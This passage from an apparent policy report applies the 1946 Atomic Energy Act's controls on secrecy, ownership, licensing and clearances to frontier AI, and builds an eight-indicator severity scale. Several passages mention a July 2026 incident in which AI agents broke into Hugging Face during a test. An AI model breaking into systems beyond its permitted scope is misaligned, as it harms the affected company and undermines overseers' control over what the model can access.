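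On 15 June, Warren kept the injunction in place, finding that none of this had put the secret in the public domain. He held that the government's mistaken declassification did not count as a release, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had seen the reports before the library removed them. He wrote that the press accounts were speculative and that only Morland had described all three concepts accurately and in detail.

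### Publication elsewhere and dismissal

The magazine appealed. While the appeal was pending, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper in the magazine's home city, printed a letter to Senator Charles Percy from Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter gave Hansen's own account of how the hydrogen bomb worked. It appeared on 16 September 1979, and the Justice Department announced the next day that it was dropping the case. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue.

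The injunction lasted about half a year, which *Born Secret* calls the longest prior restraint on publication in American history. It delayed one magazine article, and the lawsuit drew far more attention to the subject than the magazine could have. By suing, officials also publicly confirmed that Morland was substantially right. Whether any foreign weapons programme gained from the affair is unknown.

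### What the case left open

The case settled little law, because the government withdrew before an appeals court could rule. A district judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts, and Warren had found only that publication would "likely" violate the Act. Still, he was the first judge to apply the rules on Restricted Data to a writer who had never held a clearance or signed a secrecy agreement. He held that publishing a magazine article counted as communicating Restricted Data and that the law was not unconstitutionally vague. He added that the danger would have led him to grant the injunction even without the law.

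No higher court has decided whether Congress can make an idea secret when a private person works it out without government help, or settled the dispute over combining public facts. If the government's theory is right, a writer could break the law by combining legally available sources, with no reliable way of knowing beforehand where the line was. Warren acknowledged that this takes skill, and cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. As that example shows, outsiders can discover things that are not obvious from public sources, so suppressing one outsider's work may achieve little if another can repeat it.

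In 1990 an internal Department of Energy working group on Restricted Data recommended removing privately produced information from the category. In 1997 a larger department review proposed abolishing the "born classified" rule and letting the secretary of energy designate what was secret. Congress adopted neither proposal, so the rule it wrote in 1946 is still in force, and the courts have not fully tested it against the First Amendment.

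### Several nuclear regimes, each with a date

Nuclear rules changed greatly even after the first Atomic Energy Act, so calling a policy "nuclear-style" is unclear unless the year is specified.

| Year | Power reactors | Fissionable material | Civilian reactor technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | No private ownership | Government property | Secret unless released |
| 1956 | Private ownership under licence | Government property | Rapid release under way |
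| 1965 | Private ownership under licence | Private ownership allowed under licence | Public |
| 1979 | Private ownership under licence | Power companies had to own their fuel | Public |

Government ownership of AI laboratories would resemble the nuclear rules of 1947, but licensing private laboratories could also fairly be called nuclear-style, since it would resemble the rules of 1956. The regulator that Sam Altman has cited as a model for AI dates from the mid-1970s, when private companies already owned both their reactors and their fuel.

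The controls also loosened at different speeds. The ban on private power reactors lasted eight years, and compulsory state ownership of fissile material lasted eighteen. Secrecy about civilian reactors ended within about thirteen years. Private weapons never became legal, and officials guarded enrichment and weapon design throughout. They could release so much else partly because a country that knew how a reactor worked still had to obtain the material for a bomb.

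## The same controls applied to frontier AI from 2020

Each nuclear control has a rough counterpart in AI. The table uses the strictest version of each nuclear rule, except that for private power reactors it uses the licensing system that replaced the ban in 1954.

| Nuclear control | Closest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Restricted Data, secret from the moment anyone produced it | Secret training methods, whoever discovers them |
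| State ownership of fissionable material | State ownership of model weights |
| State-owned plants and laboratories run by contractors | State-owned data centres run by AI companies |
| Q clearances | Background investigations for everyone with access to weights or training code |
| Licences for private reactors | Government approval before a company trains or releases a model |
| Ban on exchanging information with other countries | Ban on sending weights or methods abroad, or showing them to foreign staff |
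| Atomic Energy Commission | A civilian AI commission |
| Patent bans, compulsory reporting of inventions, prison terms | The same rules for training methods |

US export law already treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export." A rule about foreign staff would extend this idea.

### Chips, weights or training methods

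The 1946 Act gave the government title to fissionable material, so an AI version would have to specify what the government would own. Fissionable material suited government ownership because it was scarce, nobody could copy it, and the plants that made it were hard to hide.

In an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Mining companies turn ore into yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres full of chips turn data into a model. They liken a chip to a centrifuge, one of the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On this comparison, the finished model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium.

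Other writers compare AI chips to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed deterrence by threats to AI infrastructure, recommends that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. That is good evidence that more computing power makes models more capable, but it does not identify a dangerous amount of computing power comparable to 8 kilograms of plutonium.

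An AI law modelled on the 1946 Act could control both hardware and model weights. Section 4 of the Act covered production plants and their specially designed parts, which would correspond to data centres and chips. Section 5 covered nuclear material, which would correspond to weights.

Chips pass the scarcity test most easily. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In AI Frontiers, critics of the nuclear framework expect this concentration to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. They also point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling.

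Chips can't be copied like files, but they are only partly visible to outsiders, who can detect a large training run but not its purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and only the code and data may differ. Uranium posed a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But nuclear inspectors can check for radiation, which chips don't emit, so chips are also harder to find at a border.

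Weights are scarce only as long as their owner keeps them secret. A thief can copy them, and the owner may never notice. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to a developer releasing weights to the public. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, but anyone with the weights and moderate expertise can run a model without the expensive training, which takes much more computing power. The Atomic Energy Commission could recall plutonium from a careless laboratory, but an AI commission could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

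Training methods fail all three tests. Researchers can copy them from a paper or carry them to a new employer, and outsiders cannot see them in use. Better methods also weaken controls on chips because, like better hardware, they lower the cost of reaching a given capability, whereas the critical mass of plutonium has not changed since 1945. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that compute rules may affect when people get a capability more than whether they get it.

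Under an AI version of the Act, the government would need to own or license large chip clusters, as it did with enrichment plants, and classify training methods. Model weights would need both kinds of control because they are both a product and information, a combination Congress did not face in 1946.

### Three clocks

A clock, in this comparison, is a rule that matches one nuclear event with one AI event and counts forward by the same interval. The nuclear record offers three useful intervals:

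- Discovery to statute took about 7 years and 7 months, from the fission experiments of December 1938 to 1 August 1946. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and adding 7 years and 7 months gives about the start of 2028.
- Official warning to Army takeover took about 2 years and 10 months, from Einstein's letter of August 1939 to 17 June 1942. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of leading AI companies to discuss the risks of their products. Adding 2 years and 10 months gives March 2026.
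- Hiroshima to statute took 360 days, from 6 August 1945 to 1 August 1946. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 360 days later is 25 November 2023. Another candidate is the breach that began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Counting from then gives 6 July 2027.

Each match is debatable. If the equivalent of fission was the transformer, the model design that Google researchers published in June 2017 and that GPT-3 used, the statute would have been due in January 2025. Neither ChatGPT nor the breach is a close match for Hiroshima, since people chose to use ChatGPT and the breach was a break-in at one company. The interval from warning to takeover depends less on which nuclear dates are chosen. It is also 2 years and 10 months if measured from 11 October 1939, when Sachs made the case to Roosevelt, to 13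 August 1942, when the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District.

Applying each match to later and earlier nuclear events as well gives these dates:

| Nuclear event | GPT-3 as the discovery of fission | White House meeting as Einstein's letter | ChatGPT as Hiroshima | Hugging Face breach as Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army takes over, June 1942 | November 2023 | March 2026 | October 2019 | May 2023 |
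| Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | January 2028 | May 2030 | November 2023 | July 2027 |
| Law allowing private reactors, August 1954 | Early 2036 | Mid-2038 | December 2031 | August 2035 |

The possible dates for a statute span six and a half years. Only two of the matches considered here, ChatGPT as Hiroshima and the transformer as the discovery of fission, make a law overdue by the end of 2026. The claim that Washington is late with an Atomic Energy Act for AI depends on one of these matches or another early starting point. The ChatGPT match is the least plausible for earlier events, because it puts the equivalent of the Army's takeover before GPT-3 existed.

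The takeover dates all fall before the end of 2026, so on the nuclear timetable the executive branch would have been running frontier AI development by then, most likely without a statute. The closest nuclear comparison for late 2026 is therefore 1942 to 1945, when the government relied on contracts, clearances and military secrecy, and outsiders were mostly free to work out what they could.

There is a strong reason to doubt that timetable. The Army took over the atomic bomb project six months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and no comparable war has pushed Washington to take over AI. In peacetime, the government might have moved much more slowly on the bomb. The timetable matters for judging how promptly a measure came, but not how strict it is.

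### The 1946 Act rewritten for AI

If Congress had copied the 1946 Act for AI with as few changes as possible, a five-member AI commission would own every data centre able to train a frontier model. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny, so the law might use that figure. The original Act let universities keep research machines that could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. A university cluster that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the threshold. The commission would have to decide whether that was slow enough for the university to keep the cluster safely.

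OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would become contractors, as General Electric was at Hanford. They would recruit and pay the researchers and choose many of the methods. The government would own the machines and the weights, cover the costs and set the goals. It could replace the company running a data centre without moving anything.

The public would probably have no frontier chatbot at first. The commission would have to report on the likely effects of any civilian use, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days before licensing it. In the meantime, the commission could sell access to its own models, much as its predecessor could sell surplus electricity.

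Information about training frontier models would be secret until the commission released it. If a graduate student with no government funding found a way in 2024 to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power, her method would be secret as soon as she wrote it down. She would have sixty days to report it, and she could not patent it if it was useful only for frontier models. If she posted it online, where people in every country could read it, she would have to explain to a jury why she had no reason to believe it would benefit a foreign nation, and she could face up to ten years in prison.

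Her case also shows why the category would be hard to define. Information about separating uranium isotopes has few uses outside nuclear technology, but a single training method might be used for a frontier model, a translation tool and a program that analyzes X-rays. The commission would have to release most of the field's information quickly or stop much ordinary research.

Anyone with access to weights or secret methods would have needed a background investigation, and foreign employees would have needed the commission's permission. The 1946 Act made no exception for Britain, so Google could not have shared secret methods with its researchers at Google DeepMind in London.

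The biggest difference from 1946 would be the cost. The government had paid for nearly all the fissionable material it claimed, so it owed little compensation. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of AI regulation, puts private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024 alone. To avoid buying out those investors, the government would have needed to fund the work before they did. If GPT-3 corresponds to fission, the first federal contracts would have come in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT.

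### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay with the best-known forecast of a state takeover. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people. He thinks no start-up could handle superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and imagines the final stage taking place in a SCIF, a secure room for classified work.

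Leopold Aschenbrenner's main concern is theft. He warned that without stronger barriers, American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

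His date is close to the start of 2028, when a statute would be due on the nuclear timetable counted from GPT-3. But he describes a state project like the Army's takeover in 1942, which the timetable puts earlier than his date whichever starting point is used. Washington would therefore be behind schedule even if it followed his forecast exactly.

The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes Aschenbrenner as "a big believer in the American private sector" who would almost never support heavy government involvement in industry. It also quotes him as confident that American checks and balances, which have lasted more than two hundred years, would survive the project. The Atomic Energy Commission's record partly supports that view, since Congress oversaw the commission and later loosened its monopoly. Oppenheimer's hearing, in which board members read FBI files that his lawyers could not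 see, is evidence against it.

The timeline is the weakest part of the forecast. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. If progress slowed, the government would have less reason to step in, but the concern about theft does not depend on the timeline. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which followed twelve months of work on how to set up and secure a national project, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Belfield (2024), citing a study by the research organisation RAND, wrote that no AI company met the security level needed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone a leading state.

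### Arguments for and against state control

The arguments of 1946 were mostly about weapons and secrecy. Supporters of nationalising AI in 2026 talk more about who will profit from it. In an opinion article that also warned of catastrophic risks, Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, treated ownership and control of AI as the central question. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) makes the case for going further than half. It argues that executives who predict that AI will destroy many people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, compare AI with space and telecommunications, where the government developed technology for the public good. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

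Some company heads have raised the idea themselves. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman as musing that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project".

Nationalising AI has opponents in several political camps. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competing companies discover what works, and that if the government co-owned AI firms, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. According to Fortune (2026), Michael Bloomberg warned that Washington would turn from a regulator into an investor with an interest in profits, which would lead to cronyism. The Next Web (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly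 the White House's AI adviser, told conservatives that a future Democratic administration would use the same powers against them. On the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon for cheapening labour and argues that a change of owner would not alter this.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks a small public stake might help companies buy political protection, because a government that owns part of a firm has less reason to investigate it. He would put any stake in a separate public fund with limited or no voting rights, away from the agencies that regulate or buy AI.

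Equity stakes have no real nuclear precedent. After 1946 the government owned plants and material, but not shares in General Electric or Monsanto. A 50 per cent stake in an AI company would give the state a share of the profits, but it would not by itself make research secret or require security clearances. It would therefore copy much less of the nuclear system than the word "nationalisation" suggests.

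Many specialist proposals look more like the system of 1954. Under Belfield's proposal, companies would notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before training or release. Only companies that complied could accumulate enough advanced chips. He also proposes a joint project with American allies, which the 1946 Act would have prohibited. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposal, which Hatz describes, draws openly on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Its member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits, and deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

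The case for full state ownership is strongest if the main danger is theft of weights or a small group of executives controlling a decisive technology. A licence could address careless release without moving the industry into public hands, and a tax or a public fund is a more direct response to job losses than ownership or licensing. The nuclear precedent mainly supports ownership as a guard against theft or private control, since Congress wanted to keep bomb material out of private hands.

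### Obstacles to licensing models and classifying research

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher examined whether American courts would accept licences for AI models or secrecy for AI research. They list obstacles, but they consider both policies sound and work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

The government would need a new law for both policies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, a principle called the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. No agency has explicit power to license frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards but cannot enforce them.

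The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial supplies for defence, is a poor substitute. Mark and Scher think a generous court might let the president make cloud companies serve vetted customers first, treat advanced chips as a scarce material that nobody may hoard, or require reports on large training runs. But the law is meant to secure supplies rather than restrict access to them, and anyone can copy model weights, so it is hard to call them scarce.

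A takeover by presidential order would also face a legal problem. In 1942 the Army built new plants and did not need to seize an existing industry. When Truman seized private steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

Even with a new law, ordinary procedure might be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. Public comment then lasts 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for complex rules, and a final review can take another 90. The total is 210 to 360 days, not counting drafting. Approval to collect information from companies can take 208 days, according to Mark and Scher, although the steps they list add up to 268 with the last review included. Congress could exempt an AI agency from much of this, and existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might also apply.

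The First Amendment probably protects training methods more than weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program, and a federal appeals court agreed that source code could be protected speech. As Mark and Scher read the decision, it did not extend to object code, the version that instructs a machine. They think weights resemble object code, since nobody communicates ideas by discussing trillions of individual numbers. People do write, read and discuss training algorithms, so courts would probably protect those. Neither conclusion is settled, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Companies could also argue that a language model's weights can't be separated from what it expresses.

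Licensing has the better chance of surviving in court. Courts treat a licence that restricts speech as an administrative prior restraint. They allow it if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. A safety test that ignored the subject of a model's answers would need only a substantial connection to an important government interest. A test that blocked instructions for biological weapons would regulate content, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

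The government has met that standard before on grounds of national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think judges would find this reasoning easier to apply to AI-assisted biological weapons than to the possibility that humans lose control of AI. They see little risk from claims that a licensing requirement violates a company's economic rights, provided the law makes clear when a developer is entitled to a licence.

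Classifying private research would be much harder to defend. Stopping someone from publishing is a prior restraint, so the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Only Judge Warren has applied this test to born-secret information, in the *Progressive* case of 1979, and his order binds no other court. He could also rely on the known effects of hydrogen bombs, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nothing comparable had shown AI's destructive power. Government lawyers could now cite the July 2026 breach, but a break-in at a company falls far short of the thermonuclear war that Warren feared.

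Enforcement would be difficult even if the courts agreed. Prosecutors often avoid trials over secrets because they may have to reveal more of them. When they charged Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 with passing nuclear secrets and other documents to Israel, they used espionage charges rather than the Atomic Energy Act's penalties. A clearance and the usual rules also did not stop Jack Teixeira, a member of the National Guard, from posting Top Secret documents in a chat group in 2023. AI research would be harder to guard because someone who reads about a secret method can begin testing it on a personal computer.

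## Eight indicators and how to score them

The eight indicators below score each kind of control separately, because a single verdict on whether AI policy is "nuclear-style" would hide most of the detail. The indicators and the scale are this report's own. They measure how strict a control is, not when it was introduced.

### What the indicators cover

Each indicator corresponds to part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The last column gives the kind of public document that would show whether the government had imposed a similar control on frontier AI.

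| Indicator | Question about frontier AI | Anchor in the 1946 Act | Document that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the government make training methods secret, including those it did not pay for? | Section 10(b), Restricted Data | A statute or classification guide covering AI research |
| Material | Who owns the model weights? | Section 5(a), title to fissionable material | A statute, seizure order or purchase contract |
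| Production | Who owns the data centres that train the models? | Section 4, state ownership of plants | A statute, title deed or operating contract |
| People | Does the state investigate staff who have access to weights and methods? | Section 10(b)(5), FBI investigations | A regulation or contract clause requiring clearances |
| Permission | Does a developer need approval to train or release a model? | Section 7, licences | A licensing rule, a licence or a refusal |
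| Foreign exchange | Can a company send weights, methods or chips abroad, or show them to foreign staff? | Sections 5(a)(3), 5(d) and 10(a) | An export rule or an order to a company |
| Institution | Which public body is in charge, and what can it do? | Sections 2 and 15, the commission and the Joint Committee | A founding statute or order, a budget, published reports |
| Patents and penalties | Do special patent rules or crimes apply to the technology? | Sections 10(b), 11 and 16 | A statute, a secrecy order on a patent, an indictment |

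Some controls could fit under more than one heading. Limits on chip exports belong under foreign exchange because they restrict who abroad can have the chips, but not how large a data centre an American company can build. Patents and penalties share an indicator because both supported the other controls. The patent rules kept inventions secret, and the criminal penalties gave people a reason to obey. An act that does several things scores on several indicators. For example, a contract that required background checks and barred foreign staff would count under both people and foreign exchange.

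The institution indicator should be the easiest to check, because an AI commission on the nuclear model would leave a regular public record. Section 17 of the 1946 Act required the commission to report to Congress every January and July. Permission could come with conditions. Under section 7, a company that wanted a licence had to agree to give the commission technical information that would help other licensees do the same work. A similar rule for AI would require developers to provide information that would help their competitors.

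Notes in the U.S. Code (2009) list the provisions that replaced each section of the 1946 Act, so readers can follow an indicator beyond 1954. For example, they list sections 2061 to 2112 of title 42 for both the old production section and the old material section.

### The scale from 0 to 4

Severity is a score for how strict a control is, and each level above 0 refers to a stage of nuclear history:

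- **0:** an ordinary industry, with no special control on the technology.
- **1:** voluntary restraint or a duty to report, as in 1940, when journal editors sent fission papers to a censorship committee.
- **2:** private activity under licence, as with nuclear fuel after 1964, or secrecy that officials impose case by case.
- **3:** state ownership or automatic secrecy, with licensed access for private companies, as in 1954.
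- **4:** a state monopoly, or automatic secrecy with no private access, as in 1946.

Scores of 2 and 3 differ in the default. At a score of 2, companies own the technology and publish their results unless an official intervenes. At a score of 3, the state already owns the technology or the law already makes it secret, and companies need a permit to work on it.

A score of 4 means that no company can use the technology for its own business. General Electric handled plutonium at Hanford in 1947, but it was working for the government, which does not count as private access. The small samples that the commission could lend to universities for research do not count either.

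Reporting scores only 1 even if it is compulsory, because the developer can go ahead without waiting for an answer. A control can score 2 only if it lets an official say no.

Applied to each indicator, the top three levels look like this:

| Indicator | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials classify particular results | Results start out secret, but companies can get access | Results start out secret, and only the state programme uses them |
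| Material | Private ownership under licence | State ownership, with companies holding it under licence | State ownership, with companies holding it only as contractors |
| Production | Private plants under licence | The state owns key plants and licenses private ones | The state owns every plant of significant size |
| People | Checks on staff of particular secret projects | Checks on staff doing ordinary commercial work | Full investigation of everyone with access |
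| Permission | Each project needs a licence | The state does most of the work and licenses a few exceptions | No private use |
| Foreign exchange | Each export needs a licence | A ban, with exceptions for approved countries | A ban without exceptions |
| Institution | A regulator with binding powers | An agency that runs part of the field and licenses the rest | An agency that owns and runs the whole field |
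| Patents and penalties | Secrecy orders on particular patents, or special fines | Patents with compulsory reporting or licensing, and special crimes | No patents on key inventions, and special crimes |

### Evidence rules

An act can count toward a score if it changes someone's legal position, as a statute or a licence refusal does, or if it records a formal commitment to the government. Four more rules settle most doubtful cases.

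**Bills, speeches and threats score 0.** They still go into a dated log, because they show what officials were considering. Congress never passed the Army's atomic energy bill of October 1945, for example, so scoring it would have counted a law that didn't exist. This rule can miss real effects, since a threat can change what a company does without any document changing.

**A company's own secrecy does not count.** AI developers have commercial reasons to keep their weights and methods secret. Gibbons mentions two voluntary safety measures, the limited early release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which let trusted users repair weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI's delay in releasing its most advanced model. Both score 0 because they were company decisions. Gibbons reaches a similar view for different reasons, writing, "Corporate goodwill is not a sound policy option."

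The physicists of 1940 also acted voluntarily, but they score 1 because their censorship committee covered all American fission research and came under the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had chartered to advise the government. Similarly, an AI company that makes a formal promise to the government scores 1, while a company that only keeps its own secrets scores 0.

The base is **five American developers**: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. An order to one binds a fifth of the base, and a rule that applies to everyone in the country binds all of it. The base stays the same throughout, although Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Each company counts equally, so the scores don't reflect differences in size. They also leave out any rule that applies only to universities or smaller firms.

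**A control counts only while it is in force.** If a court suspends an order, the days of suspension drop out.

Relying on public documents is a serious weakness. In 1943 the public record contained almost nothing about American atomic policy, although the Army was building an entire secret industry. The AI scores are therefore minimums, and a classified programme could mean they are far too low. A takeover of the leading AI companies would probably be harder to hide than the wartime programme was, since they have many customers, and Google and Meta must report important changes to their shareholders. A secret contract with one company would be much easier to hide.

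### From severity to a total

The peak score is the highest severity that a control reached on an indicator during a period, however few developers it bound and however briefly. The sustained score adjusts for both:

sustained score = severity × share of developers bound × share of the year in force

The total is the mean of the eight indicator scores divided by 4, so it runs from 0 to 1. A total can use either peak or sustained scores.

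Suppose the government imposed a severity 4 order on one of the five developers for 73 days, a fifth of a year. The sustained score would be 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the peak score would be 4. If nothing else happened that year, the peak total would be 4 ÷ 8 ÷ 4 = 0.125 and the sustained total would be 0.16 ÷ 8 ÷ 4 = 0.005. Quoting only one total would be misleading, because the peak total shows how far the government was willing to go and the sustained total shows how little the order affected the industry over the year.

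Brief controls score very low on the sustained measure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, not for technical or business reasons. Eighteen days is about 5 per cent of a year, so even a severity 4 control on all five developers would score no more than 0.2 if it lasted that long.

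When controls on the same indicator overlap, each day counts once per developer, at the highest severity in force. If all five developers had to report to the government throughout the year (severity 1) and one of them also faced the 73-day order (severity 4), the order would raise the severity by only 3 for that developer on those days. The score would be 1 + (3 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.12.

### Scoring US nuclear policy

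The table gives scores for the rules in force on 30 June 1940 and immediately after each of the three laws, passed in August 1946, August 1954 and August 1964. The laws applied to everyone in the country, and the physicists' 1940 arrangement covered all American fission research.

| Indicator | 1940 | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Material | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
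| Production | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Permission | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Foreign exchange | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Institution | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Patents and penalties | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **0.09** | **1.00** | **0.72** | **0.66** |

The scores leave out weapons manufacture. *The President and the Bomb* explains that the 1954 Act did not substantially change the section on making and holding weapons, and private weapons never became legal. Including weapons manufacture would produce a 4 at every date after 1946 and hide the changes in the rest of the system.

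The physicists' censorship in June 1940 scores 1 for information, and also 1 for foreign exchange because its main purpose was to keep papers from foreign readers. The government's uranium committee scores 1 for institution, since it could recommend spending but not give orders. Anyone could still buy uranium, build equipment and hire whom they liked. By the end of that year Columbia was working under a federal contract with secrecy rules and clearances for key staff, which would score 2 for information and people, but only for Columbia.

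The year 1946 gets full marks because the top of the scale comes from the 1946 Act. That score describes the law once it was in force. The Act was in force for only 153 days of 1946, from 1 August, so the sustained total for the calendar year is 0.42. The lower figure understates how strict the system was, because the Army's wartime controls had never stopped.

Foreign exchange was the first indicator to fall. In October 1951 the U.S. Congress allowed some exchanges of Restricted Data under strict conditions, which lowers its score from 4 to 3.

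The 1954 law let companies own power reactors under licence, so permission drops from 4 to 2. Most of the other indicators drop one level, because companies could now get access to technology that the state still owned or kept secret. Production scores 3 because private reactors, which make some plutonium as they run, existed alongside government enrichment plants. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) also kept the special crimes, with separate sections on communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing Restricted Data.

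Only two scores change between 1954 and 1964. Material falls to 2 because companies could now own nuclear fuel. People falls to 2 because officials had released civilian reactor technology by 1959, so most power company staff no longer needed clearances. Information stays at 3 because new findings on subjects such as enrichment still started out secret. The government still owned the enrichment plants, and the commission still ran part of the industry while regulating the rest.

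These results show that the scale can separate controls that changed at different speeds. They are not independent evidence that it works, because its levels come from the same history. By 1964, Congress had relaxed ownership and licensing much more than secrecy or exchange with other countries, which is why that year's total may look high for a decade known for private nuclear power.

### Does the choice of indicators decide the result?

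The indicators come from a law that set up a state monopoly, so they measure how closely a policy resembles early nuclear control, and a strict policy of another kind will score low. Suppose the United States required a licence for every large training run, model release, export and data centre, and had a powerful regulator to enforce the rules. Each indicator would score about 2, for a total of 0.5. Companies might find such a system very demanding, but it would be only halfway to the arrangements of 1946. The European Union's AI Act, which Hatz traces to product safety law, would score low for similar reasons.

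The list also omits some things that mattered, including public money, on which the Manhattan Project depended, and the authority to use a weapon. It leaves out that authority because, as The President and the Bomb points out, the 1946 Act did not regulate the use of weapons.

Adding a ninth indicator could raise a total by at most 0.11 or lower it by at most a ninth of its value. Removing one of the eight could move a total by at most 0.125 in either direction. Changes of that size could reverse the order of two AI policies with similar scores, but they could not bring a policy that scores 0.1 close to the 1954 law's score.

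Some indicators also overlap. The physicists' censorship counts under both information and foreign exchange in 1940, and merging the two indicators would lower that year's total from 0.09 to 0.07. They are still worth scoring separately because a government can ban exports without restricting research at home, and the United States loosened one without the other in 1951.

### Equal weights

The indicators are weighted equally by convention, since nothing in the history shows that patents mattered as much as plutonium. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who reviewed composite indicators for the European Commission, accept that choosing indicators and weights involves judgement. They ask for the judgements to be transparent and recommend sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the result changes.

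The nuclear scores pass a strong version of that test. On every indicator, 1946 scores at least as high as 1954, 1954 at least as high as 1964, and 1964 at least as high as 1940. No choice of weights can therefore reverse the order of the four dates. A reader who gave no weight to material and people would find a tie between 1954 and 1964, because those are the only two indicators on which they differ.

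A policy's weighted total must lie between its lowest and highest indicator scores, each divided by 4. That range is 0.50 to 0.75 for both 1954 and 1964, and 0 to 0.25 for 1940. If an AI policy has a wide range, its total depends heavily on the weights, so the individual scores are more informative than the total.

The steps on the scale are also equal, so moving from voluntary restraint to licensing counts the same as moving from state ownership with private access to a full monopoly. A reader who thinks the top steps matter more could square the scores, making the levels 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The totals for 1940, 1946, 1954 and 1964 would then be 0.02, 1.00, 0.52 and 0.45. The order stays the same, but the later laws look much less strict compared with 1946.

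Averages can also hide extremes. A severity 4 control on one indicator gives the same total as severity 1 controls on four, but a state that owns all model weights is very different from one that collects four kinds of report. Saisana and Tarantola warn that simple overall results may invite politicians to draw simplistic conclusions, and advise using them together with the underlying indicators. The AI totals also need to be read alongside the scores for each indicator.

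### The state built the bomb, and companies built the models

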